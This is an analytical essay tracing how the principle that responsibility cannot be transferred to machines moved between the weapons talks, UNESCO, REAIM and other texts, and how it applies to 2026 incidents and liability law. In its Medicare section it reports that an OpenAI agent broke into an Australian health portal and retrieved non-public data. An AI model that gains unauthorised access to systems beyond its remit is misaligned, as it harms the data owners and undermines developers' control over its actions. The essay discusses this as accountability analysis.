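Influence may also have run from UNESCO to the weapons talks. In November 2017, Marie-Helen Parizeau of UNESCO's ethics commission spoke against delegating moral responsibility to machines, on a panel with Kathleen Lawand of the ICRC. The commission published its report on robots that same year. UNESCO's Recommendation and principle (b) may therefore resemble each other partly because people at UNESCO were discussing the subject before the diplomats agreed on their wording.

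The institutional links are much closer for the Blueprint. IET's *Global summit calls for responsible use of AI in the military* reports that the Netherlands and South Korea hosted the first summit. Both had taken part in the 2018 weapons talks. By 2024, when South Korea hosted the second summit with the Netherlands as a co-host, a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, was chairing the expert group. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) describes him as still in that role in January 2026. The Dutch foreign ministry was therefore closely involved in both processes at once.

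This overlap makes it hard to tell who borrowed the newer wording. According to a United Nations transcript, in den Bosch later recalled proposing his working draft at the group's second session of 2024, which ended on 30 August. States endorsed the Blueprint on 10 September. The pair "responsibility and accountability" is in both the Blueprint and the December 2025 weapons draft, but not in principle (b). Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that the weapons draft already covered human responsibility and accountability in November 2024, two months after the summit. The REAIM drafters may have copied the pair from an early version of the weapons draft, or in den Bosch's team may have copied it from them. Diplomats may also have used it in both places because it had become the usual phrase.

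France and Germany also spread the 2019 principles through their declaration for the Alliance for Multilateralism. It asked states to work on the principles' "further elaboration and expansion". Apart from that phrase, which could be read as an invitation to apply the principles to other kinds of AI, the declaration concerns future weapons and support for the CCW group. Richard Moyes, writing for Article 36, thought the motive was more domestic. The two governments had promised to work for a political declaration on autonomous weapons, and relabelling the principles would let them say they had delivered one.

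Some supporters of the Global Call also knew the weapons debate well. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, attended the 2018 sessions, and its president, Max Tegmark, signed the Call. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had addressed CCW delegates on autonomous weapons in 2015, signed it too.

They and their fellow signatories used the phrase "meaningful human control", which Article 36 had introduced into the weapons debate in 2013. The Call applies it to advanced AI in general as well as to weapons. The organisers therefore took up the idea that had divided the diplomats and left out the clause the diplomats had agreed on. Many campaigners would see little point in the clause on its own. Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the expert group in March that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control.

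### The same idea in AI ethics

People who wrote about robots and AI had reached much the same conclusion before the weapons talks did. In 2010 two British research councils brought together specialists from technology, law and the arts, who drew up five Principles of Robotics, and the councils published them in 2011. One principle begins "Humans, not robots, are responsible agents", and another requires that it be possible to find out who is responsible for any robot. This last requirement is close to UNESCO's paragraph 35, on always being able to attribute responsibility. The CCW began discussing autonomous weapons only in 2014, so the British group cannot have taken the idea from those talks.

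The idea may be older. A slide that circulates online, supposedly from a 1979 IBM training manual, begins with the statement that a computer "can never be held accountable". Nobody seems to have the original manual, so the date is uncertain.

In March 2018 the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, declared that moral responsibility cannot be "allocated or shifted" to autonomous technology. This is nearly the same claim as principle (b), but the two sentences share only the words "cannot be", and the group could not have copied the principle, which came five months later. The group's statement came four months after Lawand and Parizeau spoke in Geneva. It also discussed autonomous weapons and meaningful human control, so the group had followed the weapons debate.

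The Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI, which Canadian researchers published in December 2018 after public consultations, is a more likely route to UNESCO. Under its principle on responsibility, only human beings can be responsible for decisions that stem from an AI system's recommendations. Under another line, only humans may make the decision to kill, and responsibility for that decision "must not be transferred" to an AI system. UNESCO's experts cited the declaration in September 2020. They could have got both the idea that responsibility cannot be transferred and the concern with life-and-death decisions from it, without reading any CCW document. The line about killing may itself have come from the weapons debate, which would then have influenced UNESCO indirectly.

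UNESCO's paragraph 42 has a clearer civilian source in the OECD's AI principles of May 2019. Those principles made "AI actors" accountable for the proper functioning of AI systems "based on their roles", and paragraph 42 makes AI actors responsible "corresponding to their role" in the life cycle. The term "AI actors" is distinctive, the OECD used it first, and UNESCO's experts cited the OECD's recommendation. The link to the OECD clearly passes three of the four tests, and no link between UNESCO and principle (b) does.

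China's September 2021 Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence are weaker evidence of separate origins. They make humans the ultimate bearers of responsibility, which sounds like UNESCO's "ultimate human responsibility". But UNESCO's experts had used that phrase since May 2020, and Chinese delegates had negotiated over it by June 2021. Yi Zeng, a Chinese researcher who later signed the Global Call, sat on both UNESCO's expert group and the national committee that issued the norms. The Chinese drafters may well have borrowed from UNESCO, or Zeng may have brought the same view to both groups.

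If two AI texts both mention accountability, that is weak evidence of borrowing, because surveys show that the theme is common. *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, a 2020 study by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard, compared 36 prominent documents and found accountability as a theme in 97% of them and human control of technology in 69%. In 2019, Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena found responsibility in 60 of 84 guidelines and noted that writers rarely defined it.

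A match is evidence of borrowing only to the extent that a borrower is more likely to produce it than someone who did not borrow. Suppose every borrower would mention accountability, and 97% of other drafters would too. Finding the theme in a text then multiplies the odds of borrowing by only 1 ÷ 0.97, or about 1.03. If a phrase appeared in every borrowed text but in only one out of fifty unrelated texts, finding it would multiply the odds by 50. "Be transferred to machines" is surely closer to the second case, but the surveys counted themes rather than sentences, so they cannot show how rare the phrase is. They also predate most of the five later texts.

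### How strong the case is for each text

| Text | Case for borrowing from principle (b) | Likely source of its wording |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint for Action | Strong | The weapons talks, together with REAIM's own Call to Action |
| Political Declaration | Weak, but strong for principle (d) | The weapons talks or American military usage |
| UNESCO Recommendation | Weak | AI ethics, especially the OECD and perhaps Montreal |
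| Council of Europe treaty | Very weak | Human rights law and earlier drafts of the treaty |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Very weak | Campaigners' language on human control |

The Blueprint is the only text for which the evidence from words, citations and people all indicates borrowing from the weapons talks. An earlier common source is conceivable, since the Montreal Declaration also spoke of transferring responsibility. But the Declaration used the term "AIS", short for AI systems, and the military diplomats who prepared the Blueprint had a text from the weapons talks that they knew much better. The phrase came from those talks, though it is less certain whether it was taken from the 2019 principles or from the newer draft in Geneva.

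The main doubt about the Political Declaration is whether its phrase originated in the weapons talks. Treaties on the law of armed conflict have long required armed groups to be under "responsible command", so the idea is much older than the CCW principles. American diplomats also took part in the 2018 talks and may have helped write the line on the chain of command. If they did, the American officials who drafted the declaration five years later were reusing their own government's language. The nine matching words would still connect the two texts, but it would be odd to call this borrowing from the weapons talks.

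UNESCO's text is the hardest to grade. The line against delegating responsibility, which its experts dropped in 2020, was closer to principle (b) than anything in the adopted text. But Parizeau had also used the verb "delegate", and it was common in AI ethics. A reference to the 2018 or 2019 principles in the experts' working notes, or in the comments they received that summer, could change the grade. On the published drafts alone, the simplest explanation is that UNESCO's experts took a familiar idea from the literature on AI ethics and put it in their own words.

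## What the rule decides when an AI system causes harm

The rule's practical value depends on what it settles after something has gone wrong. Two events in 2026 can be used to check this. In June, an AI agent run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into an Australian government health portal. In February, missiles hit a school in Minab, Iran, on the first day of a war in which the US military used AI to help find targets. The same five questions apply to both events: does a text cover the event, whom does it make responsible, who can call them to account, what evidence would that require, and what remedy follows?

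### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent was researching medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and texts that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. The company found no evidence that the agent had read any patient's records.

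OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August but did not write to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, until 10 September. The team emailed an address meant for tips from the public, and agency staff found the message a day and a half later. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September.

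OpenAI did not claim that the agent was responsible. Its spokesperson said the models had taken "actions we did not intend" (Information Age, *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, 2026). OpenAI conceded in a public apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, apologised in person to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company "should have handled our responsibilities better". Kwon called the breaches accidental and supported mandatory reporting. Sam Altman, the chief executive, declined to appear.

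In the written apology, OpenAI also says it intends to "take accountability", in part by helping Australia work out how developers and governments should disclose and respond to such incidents. This work is useful, but it is not accountability in the usual sense, because OpenAI chose the consequence itself. Kwon's appearance was closer to accountability because the members of parliament could question him, though they could not penalise the company.

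Of the five texts, only UNESCO's Recommendation clearly covers the breach. UNESCO's definition of the AI life cycle includes research and testing, and Australia is a member state. The Council of Europe's treaty is not in force, and Australia helped negotiate it but has not signed it. Even a party to the treaty might not have to apply it to this breach, because it largely exempts research on unreleased systems. The Political Declaration and the REAIM Blueprint deal with armed forces, and the Global Call is only an appeal. The table compares the Recommendation with the Australian criminal law in force in June.

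| Question | UNESCO Recommendation | Australian criminal law |
|---|---|---|
| Does it cover the breach? | Yes | Possibly, as unauthorised access to restricted data |
| Who is responsible? | AI actors, according to their roles, so mainly OpenAI | Anyone who intended the access and knew it was unauthorised |
| Who can call them to account? | Nobody, except through national law | Police, prosecutors and courts |
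| What evidence is needed? | No standard of proof, but people should be able to audit and trace AI systems | Proof of intention and knowledge |
| What remedy follows? | Whatever national law provides | Mainly punishment |

The Recommendation gives a more satisfying answer than the criminal law about who is responsible, but its answer has no consequences. Police and courts enforce the criminal law, but OpenAI may not be liable under it at all. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer whom Information Age interviewed, called AI agents "a poor fit for offences of this kind". An agent has no legal personality, so legally it cannot intend or know anything. Prosecutors would have to prove that a person or the company had the necessary intention and knowledge, which is very difficult when the agent did something that nobody directed or foresaw.

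The premise of the non-transfer clause therefore helps the defendant here. If an employee had broken into the portal, prosecutors could have proved what he knew and then argued that the company shared his guilt. When an AI agent breaks in, they have no guilty person to start from. The offence may be impossible to prove even if everyone agrees that OpenAI is responsible and the machine is not.

Hattie did not rule out an offence, and prosecutors might have had some arguments. Australia's Criminal Code allows a court to attribute intention to a company whose culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, thought OpenAI's oversight "woeful" and wanted Australia to prosecute. He pointed out that a developer can keep an agent out of other people's websites by disconnecting its computer from the internet. Dana McKay of RMIT University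 thought it disingenuous to call the agent "misaligned", because developers program these models to overcome obstacles. OpenAI may not have foreseen a break-in at this portal, but a company that trains an agent to get past obstacles can foresee that it may treat a security barrier as one. However, the offence requires intention, and foreseeing a risk is not the same as intending the result.

In September Albanese promised that there would "obviously be legal consequences", but by November his government was talking mostly about future law. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that he called the incident "completely unacceptable", though minor in its direct effects, and did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had broken no law. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting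 and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) cites a Guardian report that the company will not face criminal penalties.

The government had asked a team of officials whether existing offences, liabilities and penalties were good enough. On 10 November it published their 18 recommendations but not their findings. One recommendation is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit it if it was responsible for developing a model that engaged in harmful conduct and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would not need to show that anyone at the company wanted the agent to break in. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded", adapting an old excuse about guns. Australia already has an offence of this type for companies whose associates bribe foreign officials.

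Such an offence would fit the Medicare case much better than the present law. A court could ask whether OpenAI should have restricted the agent's internet access or watched it more closely, and the company's test records would be the main evidence. But the government has so far accepted only a recommendation to consider the idea. It plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027, but according to Bot Mutiny, Albanese did not say directly whether the June breach would have violated it. Walsh wants the people in charge to face criminal liability because he thinks it is almost impossible to fine such wealthy companies enough.

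Australia also relied on OpenAI to learn of the breach. The company found it only when it reviewed past test runs after its agents had attacked several platforms in July. If OpenAI had not looked, or had kept quiet about what it found, Services Australia might never have known that there was anyone to hold responsible. The plan addresses this by making rapid notification compulsory and creating a regulator that can impose penalties. Kwon said that OpenAI now notifies those affected immediately and is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025.

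### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026 a strike on the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab killed many people, most of them children. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, attributed the strike to the United States and found grounds to believe that it was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts range from 150 to 175. American investigators began work in March and interviewed service members involved, according to a CNN report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. As of September, the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). By 26 November the Pentagon had still not released its findings, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed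 by AI* (2026).

The causes of the strike are known only from press reports. Bloomberg, citing officials involved in the unreleased review, reported that flawed intelligence, old satellite imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed. It also reported that Maven, the AI-enabled system that the US military uses to find targets, had recommended the site. If both reports are right, the software probably worked from data that nobody had updated, and people then failed to catch the error.

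The role of AI remains in dispute. Palantir, which makes Maven, said there was no evidence against its software, Outlook India reported in September. Maven reportedly ran Claude, a model made by Anthropic, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this strike, according to The Next Web. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said at a conference that he believed a human had made the final decision, but he had not investigated the strike.

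*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article, has a headline that goes further than its text. The officials blamed *over-reliance* on AI, along with several other failings, including staffing cuts. These are failings of the people who relied on the AI and of the superiors who cut the staff. With a small change of wording, the headline turns them into an accusation against a machine.

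The United States had endorsed both the Political Declaration and the Blueprint before the strike. Both cover software that recommends targets, so they apply even if no weapon selected its own target. American forces were also subject to older law, which applies whatever tools an army uses.

| Question | Political Declaration | REAIM Blueprint | Existing law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover the strike? | Yes, if AI helped to select the target | Yes, on the same condition | Yes |
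| Who is responsible? | Personnel should take appropriate care, within a human chain of command | "Humans", for the use and effects of AI | The United States as a state, and any individual who committed an offence |
| Who can call them to account? | Their superiors | Nobody named | Superiors, military courts and, between states, Iran |
| What evidence is needed? | Data sources and documents that defence staff can audit | Outputs that personnel can explain and trace | Usually intent for a war crime, but neglect may be enough for military discipline |
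| What remedy follows? | None | None | Punishment, discipline, or compensation between states |

The last column already covers most of the Blueprint's non-transfer clause. A 1907 Hague convention makes a warring state responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and liable to pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. The United States also accepts that attackers must take feasible precautions to check that a target is military. An investigator would have to ask whether somebody could feasibly have found a newer photograph of the site. The answer is the same whether an analyst or Maven first put the school on a list.

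The Political Declaration lacks the clause, but it gives an investigator more specific questions than the Blueprint does. The investigator could ask whether the officers had learned to resist automation bias, whether the military's own auditors could see how old the imagery was, and whether a senior official had overseen the system's deployment. A military court deciding whether an officer neglected his duty might treat the declaration's measures as evidence of what the United States considers good practice, but it would not have to, since the declaration is not binding.

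The Blueprint mainly rules out the excuse that nobody is to blame because Maven chose the school. The American government has not made that excuse. President Trump publicly blamed Iran for the strike, according to Erfan, and the Pentagon has not published its review. Neither the Blueprint nor the declaration prevents this kind of denial, because neither requires a government to publish an inquiry or admit that it fired the missiles.

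A case that did not involve AI suggests that these difficulties predate it. In October 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Within seven months US Central Command had published an investigation and announced that it had disciplined 16 people. It brought no criminal charges because it concluded that the crew had not known they were firing on a hospital. The military made people answer for the mistake, but only to their superiors and without a trial. Nine months after Minab, the public had not received a comparable account.

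If the Pentagon does discipline someone, it could choose the analyst or officer who approved the target. Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" might well apply to that person. The Blueprint would allow that choice. The Pathways to Action, which cover omissions and audit trails, would help the investigation more, but the United States did not endorse them.

The families are very unlikely to receive compensation. American law bars damages claims against the government over combat operations and over harm suffered abroad, and it usually protects suppliers of military equipment too. The Pentagon may make condolence payments after some strikes, but it is not required to. The clearest consequence so far is a change of procedure. According to The Yeshiva World, Central Command has tightened its targeting rules and now uses AI more to verify intelligence. An AI check may well catch an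 outdated photograph, but it also gives tired officers another output that they may trust too readily.

### Three rules that can make someone pay

In both cases, the hardest question was what people had intended or known. Civil courts can often avoid that question because they can award compensation without finding anyone guilty of a crime. Three binding rules put part of the non-transfer clause into effect, and they place the loss on different parties.

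In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, the company that used the AI system had to pay. Jake Moffatt booked flights in November 2022 after his grandmother died. The airline's chatbot told him that he could apply for the cheaper bereavement fare within 90 days of getting his ticket. It also linked to a page on the airline's site where Air Canada stated that it did not give the discount after travel. He applied, and the airline refused. In February 2024 the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims, held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. It awarded him C$650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

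The phrase "separate legal entity" was the tribunal's own description of what the airline's argument implied. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" and treated the chatbot as part of the website. Moffatt had to show that the airline had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate and that he had relied on what it told him, but he did not have to explain how the software worked. He also had a screenshot of the advice. A customer who got the same advice from an automated phone system and kept no recording could lose for lack of proof. The ruling does not bind other courts, but it is a sensible application of ordinary law.

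California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, has a similar result. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute makes binding the third possible reading of the non-transfer clause, as a bar on a particular defence.

The statute does not make anyone liable, however. The victim must still prove whatever the law otherwise requires. In an ordinary negligence claim, that means proving that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury. Defendants keep their other defences, and they may bring evidence about causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else was partly at fault.

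This leaves judges with a fine distinction to draw. Suppose a warehouse robot leaves its lane and breaks a visitor's leg. The manufacturer cannot argue that the robot did this by itself, but it can argue that no reasonable engineer could have predicted that the robot would leave its lane. A jury may struggle to tell these arguments apart. If it accepts the second, the responsibility gap returns and the visitor bears the loss.

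The European Union goes further for some kinds of harm. Its new Product Liability Directive, which replaces a law from 1985, covers products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly includes software, except free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. As under the old law, manufacturers are liable for harm caused by a defect even if they were not careless. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can usually claim compensation from an importer or another company in the supply chain.

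If the city in the UNESCO example, where a caller died waiting for an ambulance, were in the EU, his family could claim compensation from the software's supplier without showing that any programmer had been careless. They would have to prove that the software was defective, that they suffered damage of a kind the directive covers, and that the defect caused it.

- If the family present enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence. If the supplier refuses, the court presumes a defect.
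- If the technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the family may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The supplier can then try to rebut this.
- The supplier cannot escape merely because the defect arose after the sale, if it came from an update or from learning that the supplier still controlled.

The last of these partly answers Andreas Matthias's worry about machines that keep learning. But the family could still lose, because the man might have died even if an ambulance had left at once. The supplier could also argue that the scientific knowledge of the time was not enough for anyone to discover the defect, though member states may restrict this defence. The directive gives the family no claim against the city unless the city had substantially modified the software. The family would need to rely on national law for a claim over how the dispatchers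 worked.

The larger limit is that the directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss, breaches of privacy or discrimination on their own. The mother in the welfare example therefore has no claim under it, although she lost her flat. Only individuals can claim, so a government agency with a compromised portal could not use it either. An unreleased agent in an American company's internal tests is probably not on the European market, so the directive would not apply to it.

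A second European law would have helped the mother. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies and agencies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If she proved that the agency was at fault for breaking a relevant duty of care, a court could in some circumstances have presumed that this fault caused the software's wrong output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. She now has to rely on her own country's law, which may require her to prove how the agency's carelessness led to the flag on her file.

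### Is the clause empty without such rules?

The case for calling the rule empty is fairly strong. Moffatt won under ordinary negligence law, so the tribunal did not need an international declaration to reject the airline's argument. In the Medicare case, OpenAI was responsible under UNESCO's text, but Australia would need a new offence to do much about it. After Minab, the Blueprint added almost nothing to a 1907 convention.

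Defenders of the clause can reply that it makes blaming the machine unacceptable before anyone tries it. Legislators who start from the premise that a machine cannot answer for harm will look for a person or company that can, rather than spend years on proposals for electronic persons. OpenAI's behaviour is at least consistent with this, since the company apologised and nobody there suggested that Australia should hold the agent responsible.

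But there is little sign that the clause itself had this effect. Canada was a member of UNESCO when the Recommendation passed in 2021, and Air Canada still tried the excuse. OpenAI had good commercial reasons to apologise to the government of a country where it wants to do business. Neither AB 316 nor the Product Liability Directive cites any of the five texts. Californian legislators could have taken the idea from Air Canada's defeat, or seen for themselves that the argument was unfair.

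The clause rules out the defence that the machine was responsible, a weak defence that failed before a small-claims tribunal. It is much better to argue that the harm was unintended or that nobody could have foreseen it, and no version of the clause excludes those defences. AB 316 expressly allows evidence on foreseeability. The Product Liability Directive makes most arguments about intention and care irrelevant, so it helps victims more than any version of the clause does, at least for the injuries it covers.

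Courts and legislatures have used UNESCO's Recommendation, though for other purposes. Colombia's Constitutional Court drew on it in judgment T-323 of 2024, which concerned a Cartagena judge who had consulted ChatGPT while writing a decision about an autistic child's medical costs. The court found no violation of due process, because the judge had reached his decision before consulting the chatbot. It also set out principles for using AI in courts, including responsibility and the "non-substitution of human rationality", and ordered the judiciary's governing council to issue guidance. The second principle is close to UNESCO's rule that AI can never replace ultimate human responsibility, but the court used it to decide how judges should work, and nobody was claiming damages.

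Chile's government also followed the Recommendation when it sent an AI bill to Congress in May 2024. These two cases support a modest version of the defenders' argument, that an international text can give judges and ministers a respectable starting point when their own law has none. But no court is known to have relied on a non-transfer clause to decide who must pay for harm.

Australia had an obvious opportunity to cite an international AI agreement when it set up its review of the Medicare breach. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference* for the review mention the country's work on common international standards for reporting AI incidents. They do not mention UNESCO's Recommendation, although Australia was among the states that adopted it.
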